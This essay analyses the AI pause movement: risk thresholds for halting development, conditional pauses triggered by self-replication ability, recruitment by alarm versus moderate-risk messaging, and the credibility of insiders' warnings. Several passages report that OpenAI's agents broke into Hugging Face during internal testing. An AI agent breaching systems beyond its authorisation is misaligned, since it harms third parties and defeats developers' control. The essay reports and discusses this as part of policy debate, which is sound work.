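Campaigners who argue from moderate risk seem to need a risk level at which training could resume, but none of the eight demands includes one. PauseAI requires developers to *guarantee* safety, a much stricter test than getting the risk below 5%. Otto Barten, who directs a public-information group called the Existential Risk Observatory, wrote in a 2023 article with Meindertsma that alignment should be "decisively solved" before anyone risks an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves.

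Joseph Miller, now the director of PauseAI UK, gave a number in 2024, when a reader of his Effective Altruism Forum post about joining the protests asked at what level of risk he would be happy to end a pause. He said that about a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction for each new GPT model would be acceptable, given the benefits of AI. That was also his guess for GPT-5, so he would have let OpenAI release it before pausing. He would accept a higher risk if there were a concrete plan to use AI against other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, but he expected AI to make those dangers worse before it reduced them.

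Another reader found even a 1-in-10,000 risk "wild", because a chance that small of killing 8 billion people still amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. A third replied that any comparison between threats to humanity's survival will involve enormous numbers of lives. The figure can also look too strict, because about 800,000 people die worldwide every five days. If AI would have prevented all those deaths, waiting even a week to remove the remaining risk would cause more deaths than it prevented. Miller's standard makes sense mainly for someone who, like him, cares a great deal about the very long future.

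A sceptic in the same discussion said he would accept a pause if the chance of doom were above one in three, though he thought the benefit of pausing mattered more than the level of risk. At a risk of 5%, he would let development continue, while Miller would keep it paused until the risk fell to 0.01%. Elmore's 5% does not resolve this difference, because it is a threshold for starting a pause, not for ending one.

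The harder problem is that nobody can measure a risk as small as Miller's guess of 1 in 10,000. One commenter put GPT-5's risk at about 1%, a hundred times higher. Barten and Meindertsma quote Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, as saying he had met nobody in the AI labs who put the risk from training a next-generation model below 1%. GPT-5 has since come out without a catastrophe, but that hardly helps decide who was right, because a safe release was 99.99% likely if Miller was right and 99% likely if the commenter was.

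Someone relying on experience alone would need about 30,000 harmless models in a row to be 95% confident that the risk was below 1 in 10,000 per model. That figure holds only if each model is as dangerous as the last, but developers are trying to make each one more capable. Inspecting the models would not settle the question either, because, as Scher and colleagues point out, nobody can say with certainty why an AI made a particular choice or how it would act outside its training.

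An international agency could run tests and collect expert opinions. PauseAI wants such an agency to test models before release, but warns that tests alone are not enough. Expert opinions would not produce an agreed estimate of the risk either, because experts' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred. A treaty that relied on an estimate would have to specify whose, and governments would probably argue about that as much as about the risk.

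Near-certainty advocates have a different difficulty in saying when restrictions should end. Scher and colleagues suggest that they might end when alignment researchers have a "years-long track record" of solving problems, experts agree that their methods work, and a cautious, globally monitored project is ready to proceed. But MIRI also argues that good behaviour in weak systems is poor evidence about a superintelligence, and any track record would have to come from weaker systems. To satisfy MIRI's argument, researchers would probably need a well-tested theory of why an AI will keep its goals as it becomes more powerful. Expert agreement might come sooner, since in 2023 half of the AI researchers surveyed already put the risk at 5% or less.

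MIRI's treaty would make an executive council the judge, rather than MIRI itself. The council would at first include just the United States and China, which would have to agree unanimously on any fundamental change. A conference would review the treaty every three years. Some critics complain that the treaty has no exit plan, and one reply is that the council could write one later. A single government could also leave after giving 12 months' notice, during which the others could take steps to ensure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of ending the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

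Some campaigners demand more than safety. PauseAI's April 2026 proposal would let a large enough coalition of countries veto the deployment of a superhuman AI even if it were safe, for example because they objected to the values its makers had given it (PauseAI, 2026). The Statement's requirement of public buy-in has a similar effect. These conditions come from the argument about consent, and a lower p(doom) would not satisfy them.

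### Pausing only when a condition is met

A conditional pause avoids some of these problems by letting development continue until a specific event triggers the pause. An AI researcher argued for one in a 2023 online debate about pausing. Regulators would set a threshold on standard tests, and developers would have to stop when a model reached it. One possible trigger was a model that could do, with 80% reliability, 80% of the tasks needed to copy itself and survive without human help. Work could resume once the developer had given enough evidence that the danger would not occur.

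One researcher thought a conditional pause, triggered by evidence of danger, would be more useful than an unconditional one because safety researchers could study more powerful models. It might also last longer, since people would be more willing to stop after seeing that evidence. It should be easier to win support for, because most people can accept that nobody should build a very dangerous system, and nobody would have to give up anything they are already doing. The researcher granted that an unconditional pause is easier to explain and harder for companies to game, but saw little risk of pausing too late if the trigger was sensitive enough.

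The claim about wider support is plausible for companies and governments, but the researcher offered no polling for it. In polls that PauseAI cites, 64 to 69% of Americans favour an unconditional pause. Respondents did not have to choose between a pause now and one that waits for a warning sign, so the polls don't establish which would be more popular.

The researcher also said that becoming much more optimistic or pessimistic about alignment would not change this view of pausing, because the view depends on whether a pause improves the outcome. Support for a conditional pause is therefore not limited to people who argue from moderate risk. The Existential Risk Observatory, whose director had joined Meindertsma in 2023 in calling for an immediate pause, later proposed its own conditional treaty. Under the version in Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, countries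 would pause when their AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable, with the institutes deciding what "unacceptable" means.

Scher and colleagues object that the field has no reliable way to predict when dangerous abilities will appear, so a trigger could come too late. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people use it as well as what they train, which is much more intrusive. By then there would also be more chips to find, and perhaps secret government data centres. Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that it is already difficult for inspectors to tell benign AI work from dangerous work.

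Others reply that a campaign has to begin before the danger is visible. One participant in the 2023 debate pointed out that countries can take years to begin arms-control talks and several more to finish them. Da Rui and Fournes expect a sudden event to open a brief political opportunity, which only an existing movement could use. Miller likewise said the main purpose of PauseAI's protests was to build momentum for later. These are good reasons to start campaigning now, but they do not show that the pause itself must start now. A movement could spend the intervening years demanding a conditional treaty. The participant who wanted early talks said that a conditional pause seemed fine and might even begin before the end of the two-year delay they had proposed.

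Conditional promises are easy to withdraw when only one company has made them. Trazzi organised the March demonstration after Anthropic removed a commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules. Stop the AI Race therefore asks each company to pause if its competitors do instead, a condition that does not require anyone to measure the danger. A chief executive could agree to this whether he put the risk at 5% or 95%, without falling behind rivals. According to the organisers, Dario Amodei said at Davos that he would agree to pause with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, if coordination were possible.

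The promise is weak because one refusal releases every company from it. If ten companies each had an independent 90% chance of taking part, the chance that all ten did would be about 35%. The promise also has no end date or safety test, and presumably any company could resume as soon as a rival did.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In the summer of 2026, employees of AI companies began making a milder version of the same request. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter followed an incident in which OpenAI's internal testing led to a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that the labs wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. The letter also called for international coordination in building the tools for this. It needs no condition for restarting because it asked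 for the ability to slow down together, not for a halt.

Signatories explained their reasons without giving a probability of catastrophe. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Leo Gao of OpenAI compared a rapid acceleration in AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. His colleague Alex Zhao compared the race to the Manhattan Project and feared that governments would tolerate catastrophic risks rather than fall behind. The article also lists obstacles to a slowdown, including the fear of losing to China and the roughly 40% of the stock market that now depends on hopes for AI.

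By September, senior figures were saying similar things. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). According to the news agency ANI, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for its rivals. None of the three steps depends on a particular level of risk, although Amodei's own risk estimate of 10–25% is well known.

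Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence goes much further, and belongs with ControlAI's demand and the Statement. It is also linked to the near-certainty case, since Elmore told Shapira that Yudkowsky and Soares's book had clearly affected Sanders.

Few of these campaigns give a probability as their reason. StopAI has claimed more than 99%, PauseAI US cites one in six, and MIRI's treaty paper argues from 10%. On its campaign page, ControlAI relies on experts who ranked the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. According to Futurism, Trazzi told reporters that self-improving AI "could be a danger to the human race", but gave no figure. The three campaigns that give a number all want an international halt or ban, though their numbers differ widely.

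## Who joins, who stays and who leaves

Groups with very different estimates of the risk ask for much the same treaty, so a campaigner might choose between arguing near-certain doom and arguing moderate risk by asking which brings in more people and keeps them. Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, has chosen to raise alarm. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that superintelligence could kill everyone, Fournes's *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything* asked people in AI safety to drop all other work for the next few days to contact journalists and politicians, join protests and speak out. In a separate comment, he wrote that getting more people to "freak out as fast as possible" was the best way to lower the odds of extinction.

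Holly Elmore predicts that too much alarm will drive people away. In her 2024 post, she wrote that people were "bouncing off" claims of urgency that sounded false, and that anyone who keeps making them ends up as a street preacher. She thought frightened people might work a little harder for a while but would then burn out. She also disliked treating superintelligence as a single deadline, because different harms will arrive at different speeds and campaigners should plan around the moments when they can intervene. A low threshold for pausing leaves room for people who worry mainly about jobs, misinformation or concentrated power.

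Years earlier, Elmore had rejected a similar prediction. She told Shapira that when she asked people in AI safety why they didn't talk to the public, they said the idea was so weird that people would "bounce off it". Polls taken after ChatGPT's release convinced her that the public would listen. She can believe without contradiction that people will accept a warning of danger but not one of certain doom, though the success of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is some evidence against that view. PauseAI US held launch events for the book in about four American cities, and Elmore says she still hears every day about people who come to the movement because they read it.

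A book that argues that extinction is nearly certain therefore draws people to a group whose leader bases her case on a moderate risk. A reader who finishes the book thinking the risk is 20% has rejected its main claim but still has a reason to join.

### Sign-ups after alarming news

The best recruitment figures come from an October 2026 newspaper report. Srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji* credits them to the Guardian, and the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva carries the English text. PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, then rose to 681 in the week of Coxon's warning, nearly 14 times the rate before the break-in.

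These figures count against the idea that alarm mostly repels people, but they don't show that near-certainty recruits better than a moderate risk. Coxon said that superintelligence *could* kill everyone, which a person with a 10% estimate could also say. PauseAI's protests in Paris, London and Berlin in the same week may have brought in some of the volunteers. The figures also leave out the people Elmore's prediction is about, those who heard the news and turned away.

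A sign-up is only an offer to help. Fournes describes collecting signatures and newsletter subscribers as the top layer of a movement, and says PauseAI wants people who take responsibility for the issue and bring in their friends. He told the Guardian that many volunteers had suddenly decided to give much more of their time. But the figures do not show how many of the 681 were still active a month later, which we would need to know to compare the two messages. Suppose 10,000 people hear each message. If the alarming one brings in 300 people and a fifth of them stay for a year, the campaign gains 60 activists. If the milder one brings in 150 and half of them stay, it gains 75.

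Emma, a 28-year-old bartender, joined the British group Pull the Plug after the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation alarmed her that summer. She then helped to disrupt a technology industry dinner to show people that they were not powerless. She said it was easy to "fall into a spiral that it's too late". Her account gives some support to both sides, because alarm led her to join but she thinks a campaign also has to protect people from despair.

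Fournes has had to manage worry among his own volunteers. PauseAI disclosed in 2026 that its money would run out in October, and a reader asked what it was telling the people who run its local chapters. Fournes replied that the group was open about its finances but took care not to demotivate people by worrying them more than necessary. He added that a new donation should keep it going for about two more months. He can consistently want more people to freak out about AI, because that fear may give volunteers more reason to work, whereas fear that the organisation will close gives them less. This suggests that worry motivates people only while they think their work can make a difference.

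### A coalition of different worries

Elmore told someone sceptical about extinction from AI that PauseAI US welcomes anyone who wants a pause. She said its members already included artists worried about copyright, members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA who want to protect their digital identities, diplomats concerned about inequality between rich and poor countries, and campaigners against deepfakes.

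The Guardian's reporting suggests that many potential recruits are like this. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK said that handing out leaflets at Brixton tube station in London had never been so easy. People there worried about cognitive decline in schools and sloppy work in offices, though younger people talked more about AI "killing everyone". In Scotland, a hundred-year-old countryside charity's supporter list grew from 400 to 4,000 through its campaign on data centres, a dispute about land, power and water. Joining a list takes less commitment than volunteering, so the charity's growth isn't directly comparable with PauseAI's.

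PauseAI and Pull the Plug tried to bring these audiences together at a march in London in February 2026. Pull the Plug focuses on the harms AI already causes and wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop it. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that Fournes told the marchers they did not agree on everything but had all concluded that AI should slow down. One musician there wanted a licensing scheme that would allow only legitimate uses of AI. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, PauseAI's British branch called the march a great success for coalition-building.

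The broadest coalition to date organised a national walkout in the United States on 20 October 2026. According to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026), climate activists, civil-rights leaders and national labour unions founded the coalition to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI". The sign-up page, Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, lists 18 partners, including National Nurses United, the Sunrise Movement and the Women's March, alongside AI campaigns such as Stop the AI Race and David Krueger's Evitable. The top of the page quotes Evan Hubinger's estimate of a risk above 10%. Further down, the page accuses AI companies of stealing work, destroying jobs, wrecking the climate and spying on communities.

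Local organisers mostly focused on harms nearer than extinction. Students at Florida A&M University walked out over surveillance and over software that rejects job applicants, WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout* reports. In Colorado, an engineering student talked about cheating, the climate and programmers who can't find work, while the Denver organiser wanted a statewide moratorium and limits on data centres, according to Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*. The president of the Massachusetts teachers' union asked for "educators, not ed-tech" in Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026). These groups don't seem to have joined because of an estimate of extinction risk, though such estimates evidently didn't keep them away.

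A coalition this wide includes people whose complaints a pause would not resolve. A pause on training would leave existing AI systems in use, so it would not take chatbots out of classrooms or stop employers from screening applicants with software. Elmore can fairly say that it would keep such problems from getting worse. But people who joined to end them might leave once they understood the demand, or press the campaign to adopt a different one. According to PauseAI's own strategy post, one of the strongest objections to its work is that a mass movement could drift, polarise or turn against AI in general. Fournes thinks that building the movement around one precise demand makes it harder for anyone to take over.

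### How many people turn up

The protests have all been small, and the counts are rough. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) reports that about 400 people joined Stop the AI Race's march in San Francisco on 11 July 2026. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, which relies on the San Francisco Chronicle, gives a little over 200. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, reported only about two dozen protesters on a Thursday morning nine days after Coxon's resignation.

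On 14 November, Stop the AI Race held marches in about 20 cities to demand a treaty banning superintelligence. La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* reports that several placards in San Francisco carried the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three people Yeni Şafak interviewed at a PauseAI UK march, which drew "hundreds" in the second half of 2026, were more guarded. They all spoke of a risk of extinction or of what AI could do.

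The October walkout drew dozens of students at one campus of the State University of New York, according to News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026). The following month, nearly 200 students walked out of an arts school in Connecticut because it had used AI to make a poster celebrating one of them, according to WSHU's *New Haven students walk out over AI* (2026).

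| Protest | Turnout | Main cause | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, summer 2025 | A few dozen | Pause | Transformer |
| London, February 2026 | About 300 at its peak; 500 over the day, by an organiser's count | Pause and citizens' assemblies | Transformer |
| San Francisco, March 2026 | Nearly 200, by the organiser's count | Companies should pause if their rivals do | Financial Express |
| San Francisco, July 2026 | Over 200, or about 400 | The same | Hindustan Times; Financial Express |
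| San Francisco, 17 September 2026 | About two dozen | Stopping the AI race | Torrez |
| OpenAI's office, 20 October 2026 | About two dozen | Freeze AI | KQED |
| SUNY Purchase, 20 October 2026 | Dozens | Freeze AI | News 12 |
| San Francisco, 14 November 2026 | About 150 | Treaty against superintelligence | La Nación |
| Paris, 14 November 2026 | About 100 | The same | La Nación |
| New Haven arts school, November 2026 | Nearly 200 | An AI-made poster | WSHU |

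The school walkout over the poster drew more people than the San Francisco march for the treaty. Joining was easier for the students because they were already in the building with their friends, though the school marked them absent. They were also protesting something they could see on the wall, which the school could have fixed that day.

The November march in San Francisco was smaller than the one in July, even though the most alarming news of the year came between them. That could be an early sign of the exhaustion Elmore predicts. It could equally be because this was the fourth march in eight months, or because people attended events closer to home.

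Turnout also doesn't measure other kinds of work. Elmore told Shapira that PauseAI US now cares less about protests at company offices than about getting constituents to talk to their representatives, and she has moved to Washington for that reason. Small protests can also have an effect. *Go Mobilize*, a post on what AI campaigners can learn from the movement against genetically modified food, notes that small protests on both subjects have attracted outsized press coverage. It also finds that sudden trigger events quickly changed European opinion about modified food. PauseAI's sign-ups have also jumped after events, while the arguments for a pause stayed much the same.

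### High estimates among people who stay away

A high estimate of the risk is not enough to make someone a campaigner. Hubinger put the risk above 10% while working at Anthropic. Leo Gao had spent five years at OpenAI when he wrote that AI might kill everyone and that "we need to slow down". *Irreplaceable* quotes both men to persuade other people to leave AI companies.

Many users of LessWrong, the website Yudkowsky founded, have worried about extinction for longer than almost anyone. Elmore and Shapira complain that his book still got a cool reception there and that critiques of it seemed to attract more interest. Shapira recalls the people who run LessWrong answering that they admired the book but that the site is for discussing new ideas, not for promoting things.

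Elmore thinks some of the company employees hope that their own company will win, partly because they own shares in it. She said that nobody can be serious about safety and work at Anthropic, and called one researcher who had recently joined it a sellout. A kinder explanation is that a researcher who expects superintelligence to arrive whatever he does may think he can reduce the danger more from inside a company. Hubinger objected in 2023 that a global stop was unworkable, and persuading him that the risk was 95% rather than 80% would not have answered that objection.

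Some protesters work in AI themselves. Hindustan Times reported that one of the July marchers in San Francisco was an AI researcher on a training fellowship whose graduates often go to companies such as Anthropic. She supported the technology but thought companies were moving too fast. A campaign that calls such people sellouts when they take jobs at AI companies may make it clearer whose side it is on, but it also risks losing some of its best-informed supporters.

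### Why StopAI split from PauseAI

StopAI is a clear example of people leaving a moderate campaign for a more radical one. According to Morgan, its founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, met through PauseAI and bonded over civil resistance, which PauseAI does not allow. StopAI later claimed a risk of more than 99%, so certainty may seem to have driven them to break the law.

Reichstadter's history suggests that tactics matter instead. In 2022 he went on a two-week hunger strike over climate change, and later spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's decision on abortion. He used these methods before he campaigned against AI, for causes that did not depend on near-certain extinction. In 2025 he fasted for 30 days outside Anthropic's office, taking only vitamins and electrolytes. He told Morgan that his work was "not necessarily about reaching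 everybody" and that he wanted to find people willing to push back.

In other groups, too, certainty of doom and disruptive tactics don't always go together. Pull the Plug disrupts industry events although it concentrates on present harms, and some of its members came from the climate groups Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion. MIRI considers extinction almost certain and pursues a treaty through books, research and lobbying. Certainty could still make illegal action easier to justify, since a blockade seems a small wrong compared with everyone's death. But Elmore mentions only tactics when she explains the split, saying she threw the founders out for wanting illegal disobedience.

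StopAI later quarrelled over its message. Kirchner stormed out in November 2025 while the group was planning its next steps, apparently frustrated that Matthew Hall was softening its talk of extinction. Hall's worry about frightening people too much is similar to Elmore's, though he led a group that had claimed near-certainty. By acting on that worry, he helped drive out Kirchner, one of StopAI's founders. A softer message may therefore attract newcomers while alienating the most committed members enough that they leave.

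Critics fear that a few of those members could become dangerous. One critic told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young and anxious followers even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against confusing violent groups with campaigns for regulation or a pause. He later told the Guardian that more people might turn to violence if governments ignored demands for accountability. On his account, a failed campaign can also radicalise people, whatever risk estimate it uses. Fournes rejects direct action because it would provoke "an immune response" and help AI companies turn the public against the movement.

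### What experiments and polls can settle

A direct test would be to tell some people that the risk of extinction is 10% and others that it is 95%, then measure who joined a campaign and who was still active months later. No published study appears to have done this. The closest is probably *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), in which Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people in three experiments. Headlines about existential risk made readers more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. This is some evidence that one campaign can talk about both. But the experiments measured only concern, which may not lead people to join a campaign.

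Polls suggest that most supporters of a pause do not need near-certainty. In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities surveyed American adults and estimated that 51% of the public would support a pause on some kinds of AI development and 25% would oppose it. Only 22% thought it even moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years, so more than half of the supporters must have thought extinction less likely than that. YouGov asked less neutrally worded versions of the question and found 58 to 61% in favour, so wording can move the result by several points. Answering a poll also takes much less effort than giving up a day to campaign.

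Psychologists have studied frightening messages for decades, mostly in public health. *Appealing to Fear* (2015), by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, combined the results of 127 papers. It found that frightening messages changed attitudes and behaviour modestly on average, and it found no conditions in which they backfired. The messages worked better when they also told people what they could do about the threat, and when they asked for a single action, such as getting screened for a disease, rather than a repeated one. If campaigning is similar, alarm should be better at getting people to sign up than at keeping them as volunteers.

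A large climate experiment found a similar gap between easy and difficult actions. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested 11 messages and exercises on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. Gloomy information about climate change increased people's willingness to share a message on social media the most, by about 12 percentage points. But people who read it did less of a tedious number-checking task that got real trees planted. Several of the other messages and exercises also reduced tree planting, and none increased it, so gloom may not have been the only reason.

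Neither body of research tests what Elmore and Fournes disagree about. People can't protect themselves from superintelligence by changing their own habits, as smokers can by quitting. Most people in the climate study already knew about the problem, and the gloomy text described its harms without comparing a 10% chance of disaster with a 95% one. Spending a few minutes alone checking numbers is also a poor model of joining a group, where friends and visible progress may keep people going despite fear that would otherwise wear them out.

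PauseAI could run a better test on its own website by randomly showing each visitor one of two versions of its sign-up page. If about 2% of visitors normally volunteered, it would need roughly 14,000 visitors per version to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 2.5%. Finding out which recruits stayed would take more visitors and at least several months.

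## Credibility with experts, politicians and the press

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years training models there and at OpenAI. Explaining his decision on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes him as saying that people at the company "earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance of this above 10% over the next ten years and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

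Within days, Coxon's post had more than 100 million views. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares it with posts about two earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 got 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about a million. Politicians also reacted faster this time. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence.

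### Why a familiar figure caused alarm

Researchers had given such figures for years. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10–20% was well known, and Dario Amodei had told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Axios attributes the alarm to the fact that a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand inside a lab for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while most people hear it as a safety warning. It asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still doesn't know how to make it safe.

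This comparison fits what Hubinger said better than PauseAI's test flight does. The passengers are on an ordinary plane when they learn about a dangerous one that the company is still designing, and Hubinger said that the risk from present models is low and that he was worried about superintelligence. The comparison also shows why his job mattered, since he is one of the people responsible for preventing the crash. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, computer scientist Cal Newport found the replies from Anthropic's staff more shocking than the resignation, because former employees had made such claims before.

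The episode is good evidence that campaigners can alarm people without claiming near-certain doom, but much weaker evidence that the 10% figure caused the alarm, because Coxon's post, which spread furthest, gave no probability. Hubinger had put his p(doom) at around 80% in a 2023 forum comment, which caused no public alarm. His new figure was a minimum and covered only ten years, so he may not have changed his mind. If he hasn't, the public was reacting to a moderate figure from someone whose full estimate is much higher.

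Several other things had changed too. "Kill all humans" is much blunter than Amodei's "really, really badly", and Leike and Sharma do not mention anyone dying in the lines Lichtenberg quotes. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier. Americans had also turned against data centres. Lichtenberg reports that a majority first opposed them in February and March 2026, and that 64% in a later Reuters/Ipsos survey did not think building them rapidly was good. With so many differences, nobody can tell how people would have reacted if Hubinger had said 2% or 90%.

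Lichtenberg also suggests that the post set off an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which people find a claim more plausible simply because they keep hearing it. False claims can spread this way as easily as true ones, so Coxon's enormous audience is not evidence that he is right. It may also make agreement with him look wider than it is.

### The suspicion of marketing

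Anthropic was about to offer its shares to the public, at a valuation that Axios said could reach $2 trillion, so many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or an advertisement. The argument for the second view is that a technology powerful enough to kill everyone must also be worth a fortune. Richard Seymour makes this argument in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), and adds that talk of extinction distracts from the damage AI is already doing. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, also argues that the warnings advertise the technology's power. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, thought some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing", according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*.

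Coxon denied that his warning was a stunt. Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that Coxon left the company two months before his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. That defence does not apply to Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) makes a more general defence in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, which is that many company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. In the newer survey of AI researchers, most of whom were academics without company ties, over half put the risk at 10% or more.

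This is strong evidence that the warnings are sincere, but a sincere warning can still help to sell a product. 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026) reports, in Chinese, a discussion between Kirsten Korosec, an editor at the technology site TechCrunch, and two colleagues. Korosec doubted that companies had planned all the warnings as marketing, but thought investors might take danger as a sign of technical leadership. Her colleague Sean O'Kane replied that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face did not look like polished publicity. He thought they suggested that some companies had not fully mastered their own models.

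The suspicion that AI companies warn of danger to market their products is a bigger problem for the moderate-risk case than for MIRI's case for near-certain doom. A company that admits to a 10% risk is still claiming a 90% chance of avoiding disaster with a hugely valuable product, and it can present itself as the most careful developer. It would struggle to sell a product that it said would almost certainly kill everyone. Campaigners who quote company insiders on moderate risk therefore have to answer doubts about the insiders' motives, though they can avoid some of those doubts by quoting academics instead.

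### Near-certainty and the experts

A campaigner who puts the risk at 10% can cite half the researchers in that survey, far more than one who puts it above 90% can. About three-quarters of respondents answered below 25%. The survey asked about overall risk, so some respondents may agree with MIRI that superintelligence built with present methods would be fatal, and doubt that anyone will build it. But critics such as William MacAskill, who share much of MIRI's worry, also reject its estimate of the risk from building superintelligence that way.

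Zach Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism and sits on the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, raised the problem of credibility when *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out. He was glad the book had brought AI safety to a wider public, but thought that treating doom as a foregone conclusion did not help anyone prevent it. He argued that certainty of doom reduces all the possible benefits of AI to nothing, and that a debate only about extinction neglects dangers such as mass surveillance and authoritarian power grabs. He cited 2022 forecasts that put the risk at 0.4 to 3%, and said that most people would not accept even a 0.3% chance of the people they love dying.

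Readers of the book protested, correctly, that its claim is conditional, and one counted about four places where it stresses that doom is not inevitable. But if someone who works on these risks can leave out the condition, journalists and politicians with less time probably will too. A campaigner who uses the book's argument therefore has to keep repeating the condition.

Another of Robinson's critics was unsure whether superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, but still rejected his conclusions. This critic wrote that people could have AI's benefits later at a much lower risk, so they don't have to choose permanently between the benefits and safety. A moderate estimate of the risk is enough to support this argument, provided that waiting makes AI safer.

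A third participant argued that a case based on near-certain doom would fail with governments in particular. The United States and China would risk war to enforce a halt only if they considered doom almost certain, the participant said, and no government would adopt an outlier's view while researchers disagree so widely. This is a serious objection to MIRI's treaty, which allows military strikes as a last resort, but less so to an agreement that relies on inspections and sanctions.

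In a separate discussion, a commenter who had spent at least a hundred hours on Yudkowsky's arguments urged MIRI to stop stressing its own estimate of the chance of doom. The commenter thought the estimate was wrong but said this hardly mattered. The commenter's concern was that a claim of more than 99.9% "sounds crazy", and that it takes a complicated argument to show it even could be right. By stressing it, MIRI might discredit a much simpler idea, that nobody should create a smarter species without being fairly sure it won't turn on us. The commenter suggested that MIRI instead tell people that the experts are completely divided, so humanity as a whole does not know whether superintelligence would be safe.

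Someone familiar with MIRI's communications work, who was not speaking for the organisation, answered that it would be dishonest for people who are sure to say "we're really not sure". The commenter replied that "we" could mean humanity, and that accurately reporting what other people think is as honest as reporting one's own view. A campaigner can do both by saying that she expects superintelligence to kill everyone, that half of AI researchers put the risk at 10% or more, and that either level of risk is too high to accept. MIRI's treaty paper comes close to this when it argues from a 10% risk. The commenter also admitted exaggerating, since Yudkowsky had not used the 99.9% figure for some time.

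### What politicians repeat

MIRI's supporters can point out that its message reached Congress. Elmore told Shapira that Senator Bernie Sanders was clearly "very affected" by the book. But when Sanders endorsed Coxon's warning and promised a bill, he wrote, according to Fortune (2026), that the "very people building this technology admit that it could threaten the future of humanity". He was citing the companies' own staff rather than Yudkowsky and Soares, and "could threaten" is a much weaker claim than theirs.

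Elmore may still be right that the book first persuaded Sanders. He could then have quoted the insiders because voters are more likely to believe them and he could defend their claim in public. His post doesn't show what first persuaded him.

Some officials were unmoved, including a senior Pentagon official who dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", according to Constantin. In spring 2026, newellstreet predicted in *On AI Doom* that the debate would soon collapse into identity politics, with safety advocates on the left and opponents of regulation on the right. The alarm that Cruz and Sanders shared in September is some evidence against this, though Cruz's worried remark does not mean he would vote for a pause.

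### Weaknesses of a moderate figure

A moderate figure can sound like a guess. TechCrunch editor Anthony Ha said that Hubinger's "more than 10%" was a subjective probability with no calculation to check. The same is true of MIRI's estimate, but MIRI publishes a long argument for it, so critics can look for the step that fails. Someone who just says 10% gives critics nothing to examine, and often cannot explain why the figure isn't 3% or 30%.

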